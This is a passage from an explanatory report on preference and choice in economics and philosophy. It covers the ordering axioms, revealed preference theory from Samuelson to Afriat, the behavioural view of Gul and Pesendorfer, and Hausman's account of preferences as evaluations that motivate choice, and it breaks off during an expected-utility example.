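# Preference and Choice: Whether Valuation Underlies Action

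## What preference, choice and utility mean

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. A diner, for example, may rank soup above salad. An agent is whatever does the choosing, usually a person, though economists and philosophers also apply the word to animals, firms and machines. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes, use them to define rational choice. Some moral philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what he or she prefers.

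People ordinarily think that preferences lead to choices, so that a diner orders soup because she prefers it. Since the late 1930s, however, an influential line of thought in economics has identified preference with choice. On this view, to prefer soup to salad is to choose soup when salad is also on offer, or to be disposed to choose it, and the preference need not correspond to anything further in the diner's mind. The two views share a vocabulary and most of their mathematics, which are best explained before the disagreement.

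### The parts of a choice

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, gives the simple example of Jill, who is buying food. She would like bread most, then a banana or a pineapple (she doesn't mind which), and then an apple. The shop has run out of bread, and she takes a banana.

Her options are the banana, the pineapple and the apple, but not the bread. She also has beliefs about what is available, for instance that the bread has run out. Her ranking still puts bread at the top, although she cannot have it. Her action is to pick up a banana.

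A person's options, beliefs or ranking can change without the others changing. If the shop has one last loaf behind the counter and Jill doesn't know about it, bread is now among her options, but she still leaves with a banana because her beliefs and ranking are the same as before. If a friend with exactly Jill's beliefs stands at the same shelf and takes the apple, the friend probably ranks the options differently.

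A bystander could see the banana go into the bag and, more or less, what was on the shelf, but nobody could see the belief or the ranking. Economists use "choice" to mean the act of selecting one option from those available, which others can in principle observe. The rest of this report uses the word in that sense, though in everyday speech it can also mean the deliberation before the act.

It is not obvious how finely to describe the options in a choice. Many people could not sensibly say whether they prefer coffee to beer, since they want coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that the description of an option has to include everything that matters to the agent. This requirement gives a good deal of freedom to whoever writes the description.

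### Ranking, choosing and numbering

The formal theory starts from a single relation between options, weak preference. "A ≽ B" means that the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent (A ∼ B) when both hold. Economists normally assume that this preference relation has two properties:

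- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If the list is short, these two properties let Jill write each option on exactly one line of a sheet of lined paper, with better options on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line.

Neither completeness nor transitivity is obviously true of people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, which is not the same as finding them equally bad. Transitivity may fail when differences are too small to notice. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between each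 cup and the next but still strictly prefer the first cup to the last.

The best-known argument that a rational agent's preferences must be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer gives her C in return for A and 10 cents, then B for C and another 10 cents, then A for B and another 10. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying some sum for each swap, however much she has already paid, though a real collector would presumably notice that she was losing money.

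A preference relation compares options two at a time, whereas a choice function takes a menu of any size and returns the option or options the agent is willing to take from it. The function can return only options on the menu, and it must return at least one unless the menu is empty. For Jill, the menu {banana, apple} gives {banana}, while {banana, pineapple, apple} gives {banana, pineapple}, since she would be content with either of those two.

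A choice function therefore contains much more than a record of purchases. Three options make seven non-empty menus, and twenty make more than a million. No one faces most of these menus, so most of any choice function consists of counterfactual choices, meaning what the agent would take if offered the menu.

A complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options can easily be turned into a choice function by taking the highest-ranked option from each menu. But a choice function can't always be derived from a ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna is a dinner guest, and the fruit basket holds one last apple. She politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. No single ranking of "apple", "orange" and "nothing" produces both choices, because "nothing" ranks above "apple" in the first choice but not in the second.

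The obvious repair is to treat taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces as different options. But repairs of this kind are easy to make. The stamp collector's circle also disappears if owning A when the alternative is B counts as a different outcome from owning A when the alternative is C. To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is such a difference, and which other stamp was on offer presumably is not. However, applying the test requires a judgement about reasons, which cannot be read off a list of the agent's choices.

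Given an agent's preferences, an ordinal utility function assigns a number to each option. One option gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it, and two options get the same number when the agent is indifferent between them. Here are three such functions for three of Jill's foods.

| Option | First numbering | Second numbering | Third numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 9 | 100 |
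| Banana | 2 | 4 | 99 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 | −5 |

All three numberings represent the same ranking, so the highest-numbered food on any menu is the same in each. The steps and ratios between the numbers differ. In the first numbering, the step from apple to banana equals the step from banana to bread. In the second, the first step is smaller, and in the third it is far larger. Bread's number is three times the apple's in one column and nine times in the next. None of these comparisons is a fact about Jill, because any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives an equally good utility function. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, used the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 to illustrate that, as far as behaviour can show, "any such series would do absolutely as well as any other".

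In this sense, Jill maximises utility when she ranks no available option above the one she takes. Utility here is not pleasure, usefulness, or anything else that people seek or accumulate. The banana has a higher number than the apple only because she prefers it, so its higher utility doesn't explain why she takes it.

Preferences between gambles allow a more informative scale. If Jill is indifferent between a banana for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of bread and a 30 per cent chance of an apple, then setting bread at 1 and the apple at 0 puts the banana at 0.7. The gaps between the numbers now reflect which risks she would accept. Frank Ramsey pioneered this method in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. The numbers still come from a ranking, now of gambles, and the 0 and the 1 are still arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

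### Why measurement became the issue

*From Pareto to Bridgman* (Timponelli, 2021) describes how economists in the late nineteenth century thought of utility as a real quantity of satisfaction rather than an index. They held that each additional unit of a good added less satisfaction than the one before, though they knew they could not measure it. Léon Walras did not see this as an obstacle, because physicists also assumed that mass was quantifiable. Irving Fisher objected in 1892 that the satisfaction from one good depends on what else a person has, so there could be no fixed unit of utility even in principle. Vilfredo Pareto, after some hesitation, replaced this idea of utility with a scale of preferences.

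Hicks and Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on that scale, but they still had to make the plausible assumption that the more of one good a person has already given up in exchange for another, the more of the second good it takes to make up for the next unit lost. In his 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, the American economist Paul Samuelson used the critics' own argument against them, saying that if economists cannot learn how utility behaves through introspection, they cannot learn this through introspection either. Samuelson also thought that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, it could give only circular explanations of behaviour. Timponelli records that he asked in the same year whether the analysis of utility had become "meaningless in the operational sense of modern science".

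The word "operational" came from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and at those pressures every existing gauge broke down. This raised the question of what it meant to put a figure on a pressure that no instrument could measure. Bridgman answered in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure by which scientists measure it, or in his words, "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". This doctrine became known as operationalism.

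Bridgman's main example was the familiar concept of length. To find the length of a house, one lays a rod along it repeatedly and counts. Surveyors with a large tract of land measure one side and calculate the rest from angles, assuming that light travels in straight lines. Astronomers find the distance to the Moon by timing a light signal there and back, but for a remote star they have to rely on long chains of inference. Bridgman held that these procedures strictly define different concepts, though most people would say they all measure the same thing. He thought that the agreement between two procedures wherever both can be used was only a practical reason for keeping one name.

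Economists had no procedure for measuring utility, but they could count prices, incomes and quantities bought. Samuelson proposed to derive the theory of demand from a requirement that a consumer's purchases be consistent with one another. *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis* (Cohen, 1995) describes the result as an operational redefinition of utility as revealed preference. It might not have satisfied Bridgman, however. Timponelli points out that verifying a consumer's consistency would mean confronting him with an infinite number of market choices, which no one can do.

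Operationalism fell out of favor among philosophers, and two objections to it bear directly on preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits Donald Gillies with the first, that if a procedure defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure measures the concept correctly. If choice defines preference, then, it makes no sense to ask whether Jill's choice misrepresented what she preferred. Yet people do seem to ask that, and sometimes to answer yes. Rudolf Carnap objected that science needs words like "soluble", which apply even to things no one ever tests. A match that burned up before anyone put it in water was still either soluble or not. Preferences look similar, since Jill presumably has some preference about menus she will never see. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations went too far when taken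 out of context. None of this refutes the idea that preference is a pattern of choice, which a person can hold without being an operationalist about length or anything else, but the idea does need support other than operationalism.

### Three things called revealed preference theory

Samuelson's proposal grew into revealed preference theory, a name that now covers too much. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) treats the theory as a broad programme with several sharply different versions. Some economists use the phrase only to mean inferring preferences from market data and assumptions about what buyers believe, which nobody objects to. The most useful distinction here comes from the philosopher Beck (2024), who in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* separates a research programme, a thesis about evidence and a thesis about what preferences are.

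The research programme began as an attempt to rid economics of utility and preference, but it ended up producing tools for constructing utility functions from choices. An economist observes what people choose from some menus, fits a utility function to those choices, and uses it to predict what they will choose from other menus. The economist can do this without any view about what goes on in people's heads.

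According to the thesis about evidence, economists should use only choices as data. Critics reply that self-reports and findings from psychology and neuroscience can also help establish what people prefer. This disagreement is about method, so someone could accept the restriction and still believe that preferences are states of mind, just as a doctor who has only a thermometer need not think that a fever is a thermometer reading.

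The thesis about what preferences are goes further. It holds that saying Jill prefers bananas to apples just means that she would choose a banana in certain circumstances in which an apple was available. Beck calls this behaviourism, but this report uses the less loaded name "the behavioural view". The version he discusses applies only to economics. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she values the red more, as long as she remembers that she uses the word differently in economics.

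If the behavioural view were true, it would support restricting the evidence to choices, because there would be no hidden state of mind for other evidence to be about. But the restriction doesn't support the behavioural view, because preferences could be something other than choices even if choices were the only evidence economists had.

The debate is chiefly about the behavioural view. Its most notorious recent defenders are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Several philosophers have also defended it lately, and Beck wrote his paper to resist them. Daniel Hausman, one of its leading critics, takes preferences to be evaluations that combine with beliefs to cause choices. The dispute is over whether an agent chooses something because it prefers it, or whether preferring it is only a way of describing the choosing. The mathematics is compatible with both views, because when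 an agent's choices are consistent enough, one can derive the ranking from the choices or the choices from the ranking, and the formulas are the same either way. But causation does not run in both directions like that. If Jill's ranking helped cause her to take the banana, it existed before she reached for the shelf, and it could have existed even if she had never reached. It could not have caused her to take the banana if it is only a summary of what she takes and would take.

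## The view that preference is a pattern of choice

The behavioural view grew out of a technical problem in the theory of demand. In his 1938 paper, Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He meant the assumption Hicks and Allen had kept about exchanging one good for another. Samuelson asked why anyone should believe this assumption, except that it leads to plausible-looking demand curves. He wanted to replace it with a condition on purchases that anyone could check against a record of prices and quantities.

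### The weak axiom

Economists call Samuelson's condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a buyer takes bundle x when she could have afforded a different bundle y. Under the axiom, she never takes y when she can afford x. The idea is that her choice of x shows that she prefers it to y.

Anna and Ben each shop twice, buying only rice and beans. In the table, (4, 2) means 4 kilos of rice and 2 kilos of beans, and prices of (2, 1) mean rice costs $2 a kilo and beans $1.

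| Buyer | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Bundle bought on the other trip | What that bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | $10 | (2, 4) | $8 |
| Anna | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | $10 | (4, 2) | $8 |
| Ben | (2, 1) | (2, 6) | $10 | (6, 2) | $14 |
| Ben | (1, 2) | (6, 2) | $10 | (2, 6) | $14 |

Anna breaks the axiom. She chose (4, 2) when rice was expensive and (2, 4) when beans were expensive, although each time she could have bought the other bundle for $8. Being indifferent between the bundles wouldn't explain her choices, at least if she always likes to have more food, because each time she could have bought the other bundle and spent another $2 on food.

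Ben satisfies the axiom, but only because his purchases don't test it. On each trip he spent $10 and the other bundle would have cost $14, so his purchases reveal no preference between the two.

Anna may have changed her mind between trips. The axiom tests consistency only if her preferences stayed the same, and two receipts can't show that they did.

The axiom is enough to derive much of what Hicks and Allen needed their assumption for. When rice cost $2, Ben spent $10 on (2, 6). Suppose that rice falls to $1 and his budget is cut to $8, so that he can still just afford (2, 6). Suppose also that he spends the whole $8 on some other bundle of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans. By the axiom, he could not have afforded this bundle before. At the new prices it costs r + b, which is 8. At the old prices it would have cost 2r + b, which is r + 8, and this has to be more than 10. So r is more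 than 2, which shows, without any premise about what goes on in Ben's head, that he buys more rice when rice gets cheaper.

Samuelson still could not derive one consequence of utility theory from the weak axiom. Suppose the price of rice rises slightly and the buyer's budget rises just enough to compensate. If the buyer maximises utility, his purchases of beans change by exactly as much as his purchases of rice would after an equal rise in the price of beans. Beck quotes Samuelson as saying he could not see "that it is really an important problem", particularly for anyone willing to do without utility.

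### From purchases back to utility

The weak axiom compares bundles only two at a time, so it can miss a cycle of preferences when there are three goods. Clara goes shopping three times, each time with $4 to spend on rice, beans and oil. The table gives the cost of three bundles at each set of prices.

| Prices of rice, beans and oil | One rice, one oil | One rice, one beans | One beans, one oil |
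|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $4 (bought) | $3 | $5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | $5 | $4 (bought) | $3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | $3 | $5 | $4 (bought) |

No two of these purchases break the weak axiom. For instance, Clara took rice and oil when she could have had rice and beans, but when she took rice and beans she could no longer afford rice and oil. Together, though, the three purchases form a cycle, because she took rice and oil over rice and beans, rice and beans over beans and oil, and beans and oil over rice and oil. No transitive ranking can produce this cycle or the stamp collector's swaps.

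The economist Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with the strong axiom. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from x to y, and the buyer took each bundle in the chain when she could have afforded the next. Under the strong axiom, she never takes y when she can afford x. Houthakker proved that whenever a buyer's demand satisfies this condition, there is a utility function that yields the same demand. The consequence that Samuelson had been unable to derive also followed. The theory that began with utility and the one that began with purchases now had the same implications for demand.

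Houthakker's result establishes that a utility function exists, but it concerns what a buyer would purchase at every combination of prices and income, and nobody has a record of that. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Each purchase i gets a utility number uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ, and for every pair of purchases i and j the numbers have to satisfy

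uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of bundle i at prices j − cost of bundle j at prices j).

If bundle i cost less than bundle j on the day the buyer took j, the bracket is negative, so i must get a lower number than j. If i cost more, its number may be higher than j's, up to a limit.

For Anna the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. Each of her bundles would need a lower number than the other, so no numbers will do. For Ben the bracket is 14 − 10 = 4 in both directions, and it is enough to give both of his bundles the number 10 and both purchases the weight 1. To find the utility of any further bundle, one puts it in the place of bundle i, works out the right-hand side for each purchase on the list, and takes the lowest result. For Ben this comes to

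U(r, b) = the smaller of 2r + b and r + 2b.

Both of Ben's actual bundles score 10, and on neither trip could he have bought anything that scored higher.

An economist can now predict what Ben will buy at prices he has never faced. If rice and beans both cost $1 a kilo and he has $8, the function is highest at 4 kilos of each. Other functions also fit his purchases, however. If the purchase he made when rice was expensive gets a weight of 2 instead of 1, the formula becomes the smaller of 4r + 2b − 10 and r + 2b. This function fits the same two receipts but predicts about 3.3 kilos of rice and 4.7 of beans. More purchases would narrow the range, though no finite list is likely to rule out all but one function.

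Afriat's condition is slightly weaker than Houthakker's, since it allows a buyer to be indifferent between bundles she can equally well afford. It matters in practice because anyone can check it against a finite set of data.

Samuelson readily accepted the return of utility. According to Beck, he declared in 1950 that he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical implications of ordinal utility theory and firmer foundations in what economists can observe. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier indifference to the missing consequence. However, he may never have been as hostile to utility as is often claimed. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student at Harvard and found that he was advocating an ordinal-utility approach from about mid-1938.

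The programme failed if its aim was to abolish utility. Defenders of the behavioural view can reasonably reply that it did something better by showing that economists are entitled to talk about a person's utility if and only if she chooses consistently.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already insisted in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) that an option has a higher utility than another because the agent prefers it, as with Jill's banana. They warned that it is a fallacy to say the agent prefers the option because its utility is higher.

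Okasha (2015) argues that anyone who uses decision theory to guide agents, and not only to describe them, needs to read utilities as representations of preferences. If utility were a real quantity in the head, like an intensity of desire, an agent could ask why she ought to maximise its average over the possible outcomes of a gamble rather than, say, make sure of a decent minimum. The question doesn't arise if the numbers only summarise consistent preferences that she already has. But Okasha thinks it is better to treat utilities as psychologically real when describing what people do.

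Luce and Raiffa's warning concerns the relation between utility and preference, so it does not by itself support the behavioural view. Someone who thinks that preferences are states of mind can fully accept it. The behavioural view goes further by treating preference as a summary of choices, just as Luce and Raiffa treated utility as a summary of preferences.

### The case for mindless economics

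Around 2000, economists including Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec began to argue that economics needed to draw on knowledge of the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), which had circulated for about three years before publication. They rejected two claims that they attributed to the new field of neuroeconomics. The first was that evidence from psychology and physiology can count for or against economic models, and the second was that economists should measure welfare by what makes people happy instead of by what they choose.

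Part of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is about what economic terms such as "risk aversion" mean. To an economist, someone who prefers $45 for certain to an even chance of $100 is averse to that risk. The standard model represents this with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A neuroscientist may find that much of this behaviour stems from fear, which depends on a brain region called the amygdala. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides on the pair's position, Pesendorfer compares the two accounts and says that which is more true depends on the discipline. Economists and neuroscientists apply the same phrase to different abstractions, connect it to different observations and use it for different purposes. Discoveries about the brain cannot refute the economist's model, since it contains no assumptions about the brain.

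In a commentary on the essay, Econlib (2006) called this the best part, adding, by analogy, that nobody would listen to a zoologist who claimed that a new study of the common cat had disproved a theorem about prime numbers. It criticized Gul and Pesendorfer for coming close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

They also pose a dilemma about evidence. Suppose brain scans lead an economist to propose a new theory. If the theory makes new predictions about what people will choose, economists can test it by looking at choices, and the scans that inspired it no longer matter. If it doesn't, it adds nothing to the old theory. The argument rests on a principle that Gul and Pesendorfer attribute to standard economics, that "the testable implications of a theory are its content", where the tests are against choices.

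Psychology can still be a source of ideas. Pesendorfer's example of how to use it is a 1979 paper by David Kreps on people who like to keep their options open. Suppose you have a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning, and can decide now or after the draw whether to buy an expensive car. The car is worth 10 to you if you win and −6 if you don't, and not buying is worth 0. Committing now to buy the car is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, since you will buy the car only if you win. In the ordinary theory of demand, a set of options is worth only as much as its best option, so keeping both options open would be worth 2.

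Kreps wanted to describe people who like flexibility even when there is no lottery to justify it. He set two conditions on how they choose between sets of options. The first is that a set is never worse than a smaller set it contains. The second is that if adding certain options to a set doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger set that contains it doesn't help either. He proved that people satisfy both conditions exactly when they choose as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued each set by adding up the best it offers under each taste they might have. Economists could therefore test this description by watching people choose.

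The slides contrast this with a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people judge what they get against what they expected. Someone who expects to keep a mug feels a loss if she gives it up. In this theory a person can settle on an option if, once she expects to have it, nothing else on the menu looks better. Pesendorfer asks what the theory implies for choices from simple menus. Let x ≽ z mean that someone who expects x would not swap it for z. One of the theory's assumptions makes this relation complete, but nothing makes it transitive. The theory allows exactly the patterns of choice that some complete relation could produce, whether or not that relation is transitive. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, then, the theory's account of expectations and losses amounts to dropping transitivity.

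Pesendorfer concedes that Kőszegi and Rabin would call this irrelevant. They believe that the feeling of loss is real, and that people give it too much weight because they forget how quickly it passes. Two theories could agree about every choice and still disagree about that. Only someone who already accepts the principle about content would think that such a disagreement has no content, so the example illustrates the principle well but can't be an argument for it.

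Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economists define welfare as people getting what they would choose. Brain scans cannot refute this because it is a definition. In their view, economists who take people's choices as given can still compare different sets of institutions. Those who appeal to true happiness are recommending that people change their preferences, or that someone in authority override them, which Gul and Pesendorfer call "social activism".

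The dilemma about evidence is the weak point in this argument. Economists often have to pick a theory before they have seen the choices that would decide between the candidates, even though every worthwhile theory may make some new prediction about choices. The two utility functions for Ben both fit everything he has bought, but they give different predictions about what he will buy next. If Ben says that he likes his rice and beans in equal amounts, that is surely some reason to expect him to buy 4 kilos of each, even though the remark is not a purchase. It would be odd to ignore it just because his next shopping trip will settle the matter.

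*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a blog post on the essay's tenth anniversary, makes a similar point about finance. Stock returns are slightly predictable over long periods, and economists cannot tell from prices alone whether this is because investors' tolerance of risk changes or because their expectations are irrational. But if surveys of investors' expectations helped to forecast prices, an economist who ignored them would forecast worse. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further and argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure could reveal some of its content.

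Gul and Pesendorfer's forecasts held up better than their arguments. The same blogger rejects the logic of both their main arguments but agrees that getting from findings about the brain to economic models is extremely hard. When writing the post, the blogger could not think of an example in which neuroscience had contributed much to economics.

### Leaving the process unspecified

More recent philosophical defenders of the behavioural view don't share Gul and Pesendorfer's suspicion of other disciplines, and they have responded to the main objections one at a time. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, but denies that this undermines the view. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the charge that preferences understood as patterns of choice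 cannot explain anything. These philosophers also need a positive reason to hold the view, and the best one available is that it lets economists avoid making claims about how people make decisions.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, after long thought, on impulse, or because they feel obliged to. Thoma suggests that the one uncontroversial claim in the psychological literature is that people choose in different ways in different circumstances. Economists have also applied decision theory with some success to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preference is a pattern of choice, the theory covers all these agents on the same terms, as long as they respond consistently to what they believe or register about their situation. If preference is a particular kind of mental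 state, economists must first find out which agents have it, and the theory may cover rather few of them.

Thoma also argues that people themselves often lack the mental states in question. Someone might drink coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No single ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both choices. A consistent ranking requires much finer descriptions of the options, such as coffee on a day without a meeting and tea on a day with one, and so on for everything else that might make a difference, such as whether she is running late or whether there is enough left for her flatmate. But she thought about none of this on Monday when she chose coffee for its taste.

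It seems wrong to say that she weighed coffee-without-a-meeting against tea-without-a-meeting, but she would have chosen differently before a meeting. On the behavioural view, only the second claim matters. Thoma adds that the pattern is still useful to anyone who wants to understand the woman, because they can infer from it the simpler desires that did move her, for the taste of coffee and for steady nerves.

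Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, approaches the question by asking what economics is for. In one example, Eve has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for hearing a Beyoncé song, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith if it isn't has an expected utility of 95, and the reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85. The model therefore ranks Aerosmith for certain first, then the two gambles in that order, then Beyoncé for certain. This ranking determines what Eve would choose, according to the model, from any menu of the four options.

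If economists want only that list of menus and choices, Eve's psychology matters to them only as a means of getting the list right, and watching her choose may well be a better means. Clarke allows that it might not be, and that psychological evidence can bear on a hypothesis about choices alone. But economists are not at fault for leaving some causes of choice to others. One scientist who wants to know why a politician caught COVID-19 will study how the virus attacks cells, another will study who infected him, and neither is wrong to ignore the other's question. Clarke insists that one can think this way about economics without endorsing the old behaviourism in psychology.

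Defenders also point out that the behavioural view spares economists an inference. Economists' evidence is mostly choices, so if preferences were something else, economists would have to infer them from those choices and could go wrong. But the view removes only part of this inference. The pattern includes what the agent would choose from menus she has never faced, and economists still have to infer that part, as the two predictions about Ben show. Beck objects that a safer inference is worth little anyway if its conclusion doesn't help to predict and explain what people do.

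His main reply is that the behavioural view is not the only one with the other advantages. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of or how it works inside. If preferences are states of this kind, a habit, a careful deliberation and a pigeon's brain can all realise the same preference, as long as they play the same role. Economists then need not choose between psychological theories or leave their subject to neuroscientists. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, defend a view of this sort and compare preferences to electrons, which nobody can observe directly either.

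Beck thinks that functionalism can also account for the coffee drinker, even if she has never formed a conscious attitude to coffee-without-a-meeting. Some mechanism in her makes her choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, and that whole mechanism can count as her preference, even if parts of it are inactive on Monday and she is never aware of most of it. Thoma, who had anticipated this answer, thinks that if the drinker's preference is just whatever makes her choose as she does, citing it adds nothing to a description of her choices, and it would be simpler to leave it out.

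Clarke makes this suspicion more precise. A functionalist holds that Eve's circumstances cause certain internal states, her utilities and probabilities, and that these states cause her choices. Whatever Eve is disposed to choose, something in her brain must lead from the circumstances to the choice. We can always sort these brain states into groups and label each group with the utilities and probabilities that fit. The functionalist's claim will then be true whenever the corresponding claim about her choices is true, so functionalism is equivalent to the view that preference is a pattern of choice.

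To avoid this, the functionalist has to insist that only some groupings are genuine variables. "Solid, liquid or gas" seems to be one, while "a red solid or a blue liquid, as against a blue solid or a red liquid" does not. An economist who ascribes a preference to Eve is then making a claim about how her brain is organised, and that claim could be false even if she always chooses exactly as predicted. Beck is right that one can treat preferences as inner states while leaving a great deal about them unspecified. But if Clarke is also right, anyone who wants preferences to be more than patterns of choice has to say something about what they are.

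## The view that preference is an evaluation that motivates choice

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has given the best-known account of preferences as more than patterns of choice. His account is a form of mentalism, the view that preferences are real states of mind that help cause choices. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2012) asked what could both satisfy the axioms of utility theory and combine with beliefs to determine what people choose. His answer was a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of alternatives that reflects everything the agent finds relevant to the choice.

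Hausman looks at how economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour, and works out what preferences would have to be for this to make sense. He doesn't rely on introspection or brain science. He thinks economists' practice is mostly sound but conflicts with what many of them say about preferences.

### What preferences would have to be

Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, sets out five conditions on preferences. Two are completeness and transitivity. The other three seldom appear among the official axioms, but Hausman thinks economists rely on them whenever they use the theory:

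- Context independence: whether an agent prefers x to y does not depend on what else is available, or vary from one context to another.
- Stability: an agent's preferences stay largely the same over the period in which economists are trying to explain or predict her choices.
- Choice determination: an agent who knows what she can have never chooses one option while preferring another, and if she prefers one option to all the rest, she chooses it.

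Hausman admits that it is easy to find people who break these conditions. But someone buying a car may already have ruled out most models because of their price or reliability, and she may well be able to rank the rest. For her the conditions are only a mild exaggeration. They limit what preferences could be, because preferences have to be the sort of thing that could satisfy them, but they don't define preference, since a person with gaps in her ranking still has preferences.

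The argument that preferences motivate action rests mainly on choice determination. If Jill knows that she can have the banana and prefers it to everything else on the shelf, she takes it and needs no further motivation. So preferences, given beliefs, motivate action, whereas an opinion about the merits of bananas might not.

The ranking also has to be total. Suppose Jill refuses on moral grounds to buy pineapples from a certain company. A ranking based only on taste would not determine what she buys. Hausman therefore treats her moral objection as part of what determines where those pineapples rank. Apart from her beliefs and the constraints on her, anything that affects her choice must do so through her preferences.

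Unlike wants, preferences are comparative. Jill can want a banana and want a pineapple without ranking either above the other. Preferences are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. Lehtinen (2013) explains in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* that Hausman calls them evaluations because he thinks they are more like judgements than feelings.

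This view doesn't imply that preferences are selfish. Hausman imagines Abigail, who would prefer the Republicans to win back the US Senate even though she is rightly convinced that the result won't affect her own interests. She can hold both attitudes without contradiction, which would be impossible if preferring something meant thinking it better for oneself.

Context independence again raises the problem of how finely to describe the options. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends partly on how much dinner he has eaten and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. To satisfy context independence, he would have to rank complete states of the world, such as two that differ only in how many scoops he eats. Nobody does this, and Hausman regards the condition as a large idealisation.

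Thoma's example of a woman who usually drinks coffee but has tea before important meetings raises the same difficulty, which Thoma takes as a reason to treat preferences as patterns of choice. Hausman replies that this doesn't help, because people's choices are no more finely described than their thoughts. The woman simply drinks coffee on one day and tea on another. An economist who has recorded both choices will still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. On either view, the economist has to describe the options finely enough for the case at hand and hope that nothing else matters.

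That seems right about actual choices, but Thoma's patterns also include counterfactual ones, which can be as fine-grained as one likes. Hausman replies that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, but if he would choose the toast, then he is now disposed to choose it if he comes to believe that he can have either. He thinks that a disposition to choose that depends on a belief in this way just is a mental preference. A critic could grant that the disposition is mental but still deny that it is an evaluation, since someone who has had toast every morning for thirty years might reach for it out of habit.

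### From outcomes to choices

Jill ranks the foods themselves, but in most decisions people choose acts and care about what those acts bring about. According to Decancq's *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's book, Hausman calls preferences among the available alternatives "final" and preferences among their properties and consequences "distal". Distal preferences and beliefs about what each act will bring about together produce final preferences. Final preferences, the constraints on the agent, and her beliefs about what she can do then produce a choice.

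The standard model of the step from distal to final preferences is expected utility theory. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + … + p(sₙ) × u(a, sₙ).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the situations the agent might be in, exactly one of which is actual. She gives situation s probability p(s), and u(a, s) is the utility to her of what act a would bring about in s. The theory ranks acts by their expected utility.

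Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes there is none in the office. To put numbers on a version of this, suppose the office has an unreliable coffee machine and Franz has time to try only one place before his next meeting. He would most like to have coffee without going out (utility 10). Coffee at Starbucks is nearly as good (8), and having no coffee is worst (0).

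| Act | If the machine works | If the machine is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the office | 10 | 0 |
| Go to Starbucks | 8 | 8 |

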